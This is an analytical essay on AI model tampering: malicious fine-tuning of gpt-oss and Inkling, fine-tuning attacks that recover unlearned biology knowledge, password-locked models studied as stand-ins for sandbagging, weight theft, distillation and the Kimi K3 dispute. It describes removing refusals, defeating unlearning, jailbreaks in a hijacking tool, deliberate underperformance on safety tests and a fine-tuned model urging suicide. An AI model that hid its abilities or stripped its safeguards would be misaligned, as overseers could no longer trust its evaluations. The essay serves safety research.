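Adding safety examples to fine-tuning data is a clearer case of research carrying over from open to closed models, though the method may not have reached any commercial service. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama, an open-weight model without safety training, on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful requests paired with refusals. The added refusals made it safer. Qi and colleagues then tried the same safety examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. When they mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples, the share of most-harmful replies fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Mixing 500 into the harmless Alpaca data lowered the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The models were still less safe than before fine-tuning.

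A provider can require this mixture, whereas a developer that has published its weights can only recommend it, and someone who wants to remove the safeguards will leave the refusals out. OpenAI and Microsoft don't mention the technique in their descriptions of safety checks, so it is unclear whether either uses it.

This weakens one part of the objection. Bianchi and colleagues worked on an open model, but their method offers the most protection where a company controls the training. Hossain and colleagues point out that the same is true of the other defences that act during or after fine-tuning. Counting every paper on harmful fine-tuning as a repair to open release therefore includes some that do little to protect open models from deliberate attackers. In the first section's accounting, M excludes the benefit of that work to closed services.

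### How much a closed provider needs

Defences that harden a model in advance are harder to classify. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might train large models beforehand to resist harmful fine-tuning, the approach that TAR later took. A limited defence of this kind is more useful in a service than in an open release, because customers' fine-tuning jobs are often small. Training on fifty examples three times in batches of ten takes only 15 steps, far fewer than the several hundred that the best defences withstand. However, a loss of general ability like TAR's would still discourage a company from using such a defence.

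The provider also has an option that a developer of open models lacks. It can refuse a customer or close the service. This limits how much any defence can be worth to it. Suppose a fine-tuning service brings benefits V, its misuse does harm C, and research prevents S of that harm, where S is at most C. If the provider weighs all benefits and harms and runs the service only when it does more good than harm, the research adds

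max(0, V − C + S) − max(0, V − C).

For example, suppose the service provides a benefit V of 3 and causes a harm C of 5, and the research prevents an amount S of 4 of that harm. Without the research, the provider closes the service and the net value is 0. With it, the net value is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. The research prevents 4 units of harm but adds only 2 units of value, because closing the service would have prevented all 5 units of harm. No defence, however good, can add more than V.

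A developer that has already published its weights can't withdraw them, so all the harm that research prevents is a gain. This supports the critics, because the research is worth most where a choice can't be undone. But the calculation assumes that a company will close its service when it ought to. A real company may care more about its revenue than about harm to outsiders and keep the service open, in which case a defence would prevent the full 4 units of harm.

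OpenAI's withdrawal also fits the critics' argument. Until 2026, its service was a major counterexample to the claim that tampering requires the weights. In May, OpenAI began turning away new customers, while anyone who had downloaded Llama-2 could keep fine-tuning it. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon followed, outsiders would have no authorised way to train closed models, and that claim would be nearly true again, apart from theft.

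A company that never released weights or sold fine-tuning would still need to know why fine-tuning can cause accidental harm, because developers fine-tune their own models to add skills, change their style and test their safety. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. An internal version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals recommended suicide to users unprompted, and training it on harmless data made this worse.

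## Malicious fine-tuning as a test of what a model can do: gpt-oss

A developer can tamper with its own model to find out how dangerous others could make it. This is a form of elicitation, which means trying to find the most a model can do, including abilities it does not show by default. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Experiments on smaller models suggest that the same kind of test is useful to a developer that never intends to publish its model.

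### The question OpenAI asked

Developers of open models had usually judged how dangerous a release was by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's study, objected that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. They proposed malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, as a determined attacker would, and then tests it.

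The assumed attacker has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than those used to test TAR and Deep Ignorance.

OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for classifying dangerous abilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get anyway. The month before, OpenAI had treated one of its closed systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

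### Training the model towards harm

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They ran it on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability when they mildly adjusted the settings. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions from public and in-house collections. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player finds hidden text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. They blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They described these methods only in outline and did not release the tampered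 weights.

### What the training changed

Counting refusals can mislead, as one biology test shows. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate level of human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

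They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
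| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The study's abstract says that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, a claim that fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

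Training improved cybersecurity performance much less. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. It didn't try the browser 74% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches.

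An attacker could also keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public source code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but they would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. It also reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

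The table comparing gpt-oss with other open models errs on the side of caution, because it probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, so the other models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores.

The finding about High is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple software tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. Each of these would mean the model could do more than they measured. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

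They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Even if every developer shows that its model adds little to what is already public, open models could still reach High capability through a series of small increases.

### Inkling and the moving comparison

In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. Before release, the company did a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

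Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists malicious fine-tuning alongside internal tests and outside testing by four organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

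According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company suppressed refusals in some versions of the model to estimate its abilities without safeguards. The card gives scores for how the released model handles harmful requests but none for these versions, so readers can't tell from it how close the result was.

The conclusion about Inkling resembles the one about gpt-oss, but Inkling was compared with much stronger models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, compared with 24 for gpt-oss-120b, and that the best Chinese open models were still ahead. General ability is not the same as dangerous ability, but two findings of "little added risk" less than a year apart are compatible with a large rise in the capability of models anyone can download, which is the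 problem Wallace and colleagues described. Thinking Machines partly agrees, calling it important but not sufficient that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities.

### Using tampering to anticipate jailbreaks

A tampering test on an open model imitates what attackers will do. The same kind of test can reveal knowledge in a closed model that a jailbreak might reach, as with the relearning tests on unlearned models.

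Engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect them to carry. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrowed this idea, asking whether tampering, as the heavier load, could show how badly a model might fail on an unforeseen prompt.

They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and applied eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge, saving eight versions at different points in each run. Adding the TAR model its inventors had published made 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or the internal activity. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

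For some of the methods, the table gives the best version's score on the hazardous biology questions. Guessing would score 25%. The last column gives ratings of the model's written answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
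| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A developer that tested representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, only with prompts would think the knowledge was gone, but at most sixteen steps of fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR resisted fine-tuning best but left the model barely able to write.

Che and colleagues then compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that the researchers building the defences could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So if a little fine-tuning can't bring the knowledge back, a new jailbreak probably can't either, though the five exceptions mean this isn't guaranteed.

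Tampering attacks were less useful for predicting exactly how well prompt attacks would work. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under other prompt attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. They repeated the comparison on eight models trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

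The 65 models also all descend from one small Llama, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 separate models would be. Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently. A closed developer would also find it hard to act on a large gap between the two kinds of attack, since prompts may never recover the knowledge that fine-tuning does.

### Models that hide what they can do

Prompting can also understate a model's abilities because the model does worse than it could. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and one worry is that a future model might do it during safety tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with a known hidden ability so they could measure how much of it fine-tuning would recover.

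The researchers trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they fine-tuned these models without using the password. The tasks included programming, maths, multiple-choice exams and explaining mistakes in code.

A few good example answers were usually enough to recover the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, one example often recovered most of it, while the multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred. Examples from one area of maths also unlocked the others, and this sometimes worked even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords.

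Recovery was much less complete when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked models then did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which estimated dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Testers may have no better examples if the model is already more capable than they are.

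They also tried reinforcement learning with no examples, only a check on whether each answer was right. This usually worked for programming, but in maths the locked model started out imitating a very weak one, so it rarely produced a right answer to reward and learned little.

These results help interpret the small gains in gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores, which might mean that the model lacked the ability or that reinforcement learning failed to elicit it. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, which is close to the favourable case in the password experiments, and saw no improvement. That makes a large hidden ability less likely, although the solutions came from easier puzzles than the professional ones.

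A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for some other reason. In a small-scale test, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Casper and colleagues also cite *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which Hofstätter and colleagues compare elicitation techniques, as one of the studies in which changing a model drew out harmful behaviour or abilities.

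### Closed developers testing their own weights

Developers already use these methods on models whose weights they keep private. Greenblatt and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 and plans by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to fine-tune models during safety tests. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which it used to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. It also trained the refusals out of o4-mini.

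A closed developer therefore needs to test what its model can be made to do in all three closed worlds, since users can attempt jailbreaks in each. It needs to simulate an attacker who spends a million dollars on fine-tuning only if someone might steal the weights. That part of the gpt-oss study informed the decision to release the weights.

The value of a test for that decision depends on how often it misses a dangerous model. In an invented example, a release brings benefits of 8, and the developer thinks it equally likely to add 2 units of harm or 20. Without a test, the expected result of releasing is 8 − 11 = −3, so the developer should keep the weights closed and get 0. With a test that misses a share m of the dangerous models, and a policy of publishing whatever passes, the expected result is

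½ · (8 − 2) + ½ · m · (8 − 20) = 3 − 6m.

A perfect test is worth 3, one that misses a quarter of the dangerous models is worth 1.5, and one that misses half is worth nothing. Weak elicitation raises m, the share of dangerous models the test misses, so the limits on OpenAI's training matter. Even a perfect test is worth nothing for this purpose to a developer that will never publish, so here the critics are right that the research serves a need created by release.

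### What public weights added to the tests

Outside groups can sometimes test a model before its weights are public, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss and four organisations did with Inkling. Publishing the weights also lets people the company did not choose test the model. They can't repeat OpenAI's training exactly, because OpenAI described it only in outline, and few could match its budget, but they can try to draw more capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. For the version of o3 without refusals, they have only OpenAI's figures.

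Public weights also let outsiders compare models from different developers. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* compares five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. It multiplies a model's accuracy on dangerous questions by how often the model complies with dangerous requests, and this product grows with model size once the safeguards are removed. The Safety Gap Toolkit can remove safeguards only by fine-tuning and by editing out refusal, so it may understate the danger. Outsiders could not make even this comparison across several companies' closed models.

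The methods research is the clearest benefit. Che and colleagues worked mostly at universities and used a Llama model, and Greenblatt and colleagues locked models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Their findings help closed developers and their auditors, so the benefit falls outside M and counts in full. Che and colleagues also published 64 of their unlearned models. But the models in both studies had at most 8 billion weights, and models of that size would remain available even if nobody published another frontier model. Checking whether the results hold for much larger models would require either open weights near the frontier or a developer willing to give researchers access.

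Developers can offer such access through a hosted service. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, to support safety research on open-weight models. One suggested area, making models safer to open, is the kind of work the critics have in mind, but the others, on how alignment fails and how to measure and forecast risk, matter for closed models too. A closed developer could fund fine-tuning research in the same way. It would have to allow more than ordinary fine-tuning for researchers to repeat everything Che and colleagues did, because some of their attacks directly changed a model's internal activity.

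## Stolen weights

Even a developer that never publishes its weights or sells fine-tuning can have them stolen. Supporters of tamper resistance use this as a second reply to critics, arguing that safeguards built into closed weights could still limit misuse after a theft.

When somebody copies a closed model's weights, the filters, account checks and monitoring around the model stay on the developer's servers. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could find and ban them partly because it runs the model itself, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It would not be able to see what a thief did with a stolen copy.

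A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for models of that time. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

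### Theft and distillation

Most reported cases of model copying involve no stolen weights. In distillation, a company sends many prompts to somebody else's model and trains its own model, which has its own weights, to imitate the answers. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities extracted from American models.

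Tamper resistance does nothing against distillation, because a company that distils a model never changes the original. The company also decides which safeguards the copy gets. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that when American lawmakers announced their investigation of Chinese models, they were concerned about cheaper systems that lack the safety protections of the originals. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does limit what others can distil from it, but that benefit doesn't depend on whether the removal would survive fine-tuning.

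Developers defend against distillation mainly through the service that gives users access to the model. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document, describes Anthropic's approach. The company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copy noticeably better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. Anthropic therefore shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and paraphrases some of what the model writes between tool calls. When it tested these defences by fine-tuning other models on the resulting transcripts, the models improved clearly less at coding and cyberattacks than they did without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed.

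Outsiders can also steal the use of a model or the know-how behind it.

| What the outsider gets | How the outsider uses it | Can tamper resistance help? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | Trains a new model on them | No |
| Access to a running model | Sends requests at somebody else's expense | No |
| The developer's methods | Trains a new model with them | No |
| The weights | Runs and changes the model privately | Possibly |

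Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected models and uses them to plan break-ins. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the tool's instructions with a decoy server. The attackers had included a jailbreak because they could only send prompts to the hijacked models. In a similar case in April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data suppliers obtained a key to its service. They could use several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but they did not get any weights.

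Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it isn't a single file. People can pass some of it on in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A safeguard in the developer's weights doesn't affect a model that someone else trains from scratch with the same methods.

According to rud.is's summary of its report, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make weight theft more attractive, because they make every other way of using a model without its safeguards harder.

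### How well developers protect their weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They include exploiting outdated software, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

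| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The cost rises steeply with each level. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. At SL5 a developer would also keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers.

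In 2024 RAND said that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, has made a first attempt at detailed requirements, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* Nevo, who led the RAND study, has proposed a national programme to meet that level.

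The leading developers appear to fall well short of it. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify this. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same assessments as placing both below SL3.

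Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the report, says that Anthropic admitted it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers. OpenAI replied that it protects its models with many layers of security and uses AI in its defences, but it did not claim to be safe from states.

Anthropic's own risk report is consistent with this. Its protections for its more dangerous models are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. rud.is reports that they exclude sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods, and that Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3. RAND's SL3 is a different standard that covers insiders more broadly, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3.

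### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta shared it with approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted it on a public site within about a week. The other is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The LLaMA weights got out through people with authorized access, which is one of the attack routes on RAND's list. Neither case shows a foreign state breaking into a well-defended company.

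On September 30, 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about this risk. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and details of their defences. He warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but few thefts of weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (in French translation).

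There may have been more thefts than the few that are publicly known. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and several of its experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks. A state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. But a frontier model takes up terabytes, so a thief has to move an unusually large file out of a network unnoticed. The public record also doesn't show how often companies stopped an attempt, which is part of what Khanna asked, and it gives no reliable estimate of the chance of theft.

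### Which thieves a safeguard would stop

The thieves most likely to defeat a company's security are also the most able to break its safeguards. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. On that budget, spending $10,000 or even $1 million to break a safeguard is a minor expense, and outside testers have broken the best defences against fine-tuning for far less. A state also has specialists who can collect the necessary training data.

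A state that steals a model may not need to break its safeguards. If it wants the model for its economy or army, or to learn how to build better ones, it may not care that the model refuses questions about viruses. Khanna's fear that China could erase the American lead would then come true even if the safeguards held.

Tamper resistance helps more if stolen weights spread, as LLaMA's did, because some people who download them will lack the skill, data or money to retrain the model. But one capable person can remove the safeguard and share the altered copy, which others can then use without retraining it themselves. Casper counted roughly 7,000 altered open models, which suggests that somebody would do this. Large sharing sites would probably delete copies of a stolen model, which might slow its spread but wouldn't stop people from exchanging files privately.

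The smaller LLaMA models could run on an ordinary person's computer, but very few people own hardware that can run a frontier model of several terabytes. Someone who can arrange to run one can probably also fine-tune it, since both mostly require renting enough chips. Other people might use the stolen model through a criminal service, but only its operators would have to remove the safeguards.

So the safeguard mainly stops people who can run the model but can't retrain it or get a retrained copy. That group may be large in the first days after a leak and then shrink quickly. The delay still has some value because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

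A state that steals weights could lose them in turn, and they could end up with amateurs. RAND mentions severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, and gives as one example the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. The safeguard would then help only if the state had kept the model in its original form.

### An invented insurance calculation

The expected benefit of a safeguard against theft is

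benefit = p · s · H,

where p is the chance that somebody steals the weights, s is the share of the resulting harm that comes from users whom the safeguard would stop, and H is the harm that the theft would add if the model had no such safeguard. H counts only harm beyond what people could do with models that are already public.

The numbers in this table are invented and have no basis in data. They show how much each factor matters.

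| Invented case | p | s | H | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2 |
| Theft is less likely | 1% | 20% | 100 | 0.2 |
| Theft is more likely | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| A state keeps the weights to itself | 10% | 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| The weights spread to many amateurs | 10% | 60% | 100 | 6 |
| The model is far more dangerous | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 20 |

Once weights are published, everyone has them, so p is 100%. If the other two numbers stayed at their starting values, the safeguard would be worth 20 instead of 2. If the chance of theft is one in ten, a safeguard on a closed model would therefore bring about a tenth of the benefit it would bring after open release. The true fraction is probably smaller, because open release reaches more of the unskilled users whom a safeguard might stop.

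The developer could also spend the money on security. In the starting case, suppose better security halves the chance of theft, from 10% to 5%. That prevents 5 units of expected harm, more than twice as much as the safeguard. In general, if security lowers the chance from p to q, it prevents more harm than the safeguard does when

(p − q) / p > s.

H cancels out, so a more dangerous model makes both investments more valuable but doesn't change which one is better. If the safeguard would stop a fifth of the harm, security has to cut the chance of theft by more than a fifth to be the better investment. Security also has the advantage of protecting against thieves of any skill level.

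The two investments overlap. Once security has halved the chance of theft, the safeguard prevents 1 unit instead of 2, so together they prevent 6 units.

A single value for s hides a difference between thieves. In another invented case, there is an 8% chance that a state steals the weights and keeps them, and a 2% chance that an insider leaks them to the public. The safeguard stops 1% of the harm from the state and 30% of the harm from the leak, and the harm is 100 in both. Its benefit is then

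0.08 · 0.01 · 100 + 0.02 · 0.30 · 100 = 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68.

Leaks make up only a fifth of the total risk of theft but account for nearly nine-tenths of the safeguard's value. Ordinary security also prevents leaks best. If a company improved its security to about SL3, lowering the chance of a leak to 0.5% but the chance of state theft only to 7%, it would prevent 2.5 units of expected harm and reduce the safeguard's benefit to 0.22. A larger share of the remaining risk would then come from states, against which the safeguard helps least.

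The calculation could still favour a safeguard at higher levels of security. Going beyond SL3 takes much more money, and some of the measures slow down the company's own research. SL5 was not achievable at any price when RAND wrote its report. If security can't improve further at a reasonable price, a safeguard with few drawbacks is worth adding even when it prevents only 0.22 units. Filtering the training data might be such a safeguard, since it barely lowered general ability in the experiments described earlier. A defence that greatly lowers ability, such as TAR, would have to prevent far more harm to be worth adding.

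### Whether developers buy this insurance

It is unclear whether any developer builds safeguards into its closed weights because it fears theft. The clearest arguments for doing so come from outside the companies, for example in the essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

Anthropic relies heavily on protections that would not restrict someone who already had a copy of a model's weights. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists these protections for its more dangerous models: classifiers that block requests as they arrive, later monitoring, access controls, payments to outsiders who find flaws, threat intelligence, rapid response and security for the weights, which makes theft less likely.

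Anthropic's 2026 models include Mythos 5, which is unusually good at cyberattacks and available only by invitation, and Fable 5, which is available to the public. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that block more requests. If so, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

Adding a strong safeguard inside its weights wouldn't move a company up RAND's scale either, because the levels measure how hard the weights are to steal. RAND says that planning to limit harm after a theft is important but outside its study.

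GRAM might let a company combine safeguards with security, because it keeps knowledge of sensitive subjects in removable modules. The company could run the version without modules on the many servers that the public uses, and keep the virology module on a few better-guarded machines. A thief who copied the public version would then get a model without most of the virology knowledge, and would have to train it on the subject.

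## Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute: when others publish anyway

A company can keep its own weights private and safe from theft, but that doesn't stop another company from publishing a model that is nearly as capable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published such a model in July 2026.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own services on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights. In Moonshot's tests, it trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but generally beat the others. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, confirms that Moonshot released the weights on July 27.

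Safety research does not seem to have been a motive for publishing Kimi K3's weights. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the company aims to spread advanced AI faster and promote research into artificial general intelligence. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, adds a commercial reason. Moonshot had so little computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers within days, and publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

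Before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they place it well behind the leading American models. One test used 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code, and K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged step 28.5. K3 still completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and it did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks.

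K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. An attacker would therefore not have to tamper with K3 to get this kind of help, so tamper resistance would not have helped. Research on defences reduces the harm from another developer's model only if that developer trains in an effective safeguard.

After K3's release, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and reports followed that the government might act against Chinese models themselves, according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*. White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends published *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

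### The letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia and Microsoft led the July 24 open letter, which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. About 25 companies signed at first. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Anthropic did not sign.

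The signatories claim that open weights let many researchers and developers examine models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also claim that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use. They support the first claim by comparing open weights with open-source software, where public code has sometimes proved more secure than secret code. They cite no experiment and name no safeguard that came out of an open release.

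The comparison with software is weaker than it seems. People who run a program with a security flaw usually have a reason to install the corrected version, because the flaw endangers them. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a version with better ones. The signatories partly concede this when they write that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they don't say how much of the community's work on safeguards addresses that problem.

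Amodei answered on July 27 in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little against misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he rejected both of the letter's safety claims as stated, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

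His main evidence is his expectation that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. To support his claim about safeguards, he makes only the general points that developers of open models can hardly apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw a release. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models add risk and whether methods such as GRAM can reduce it.

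Each side has money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business.

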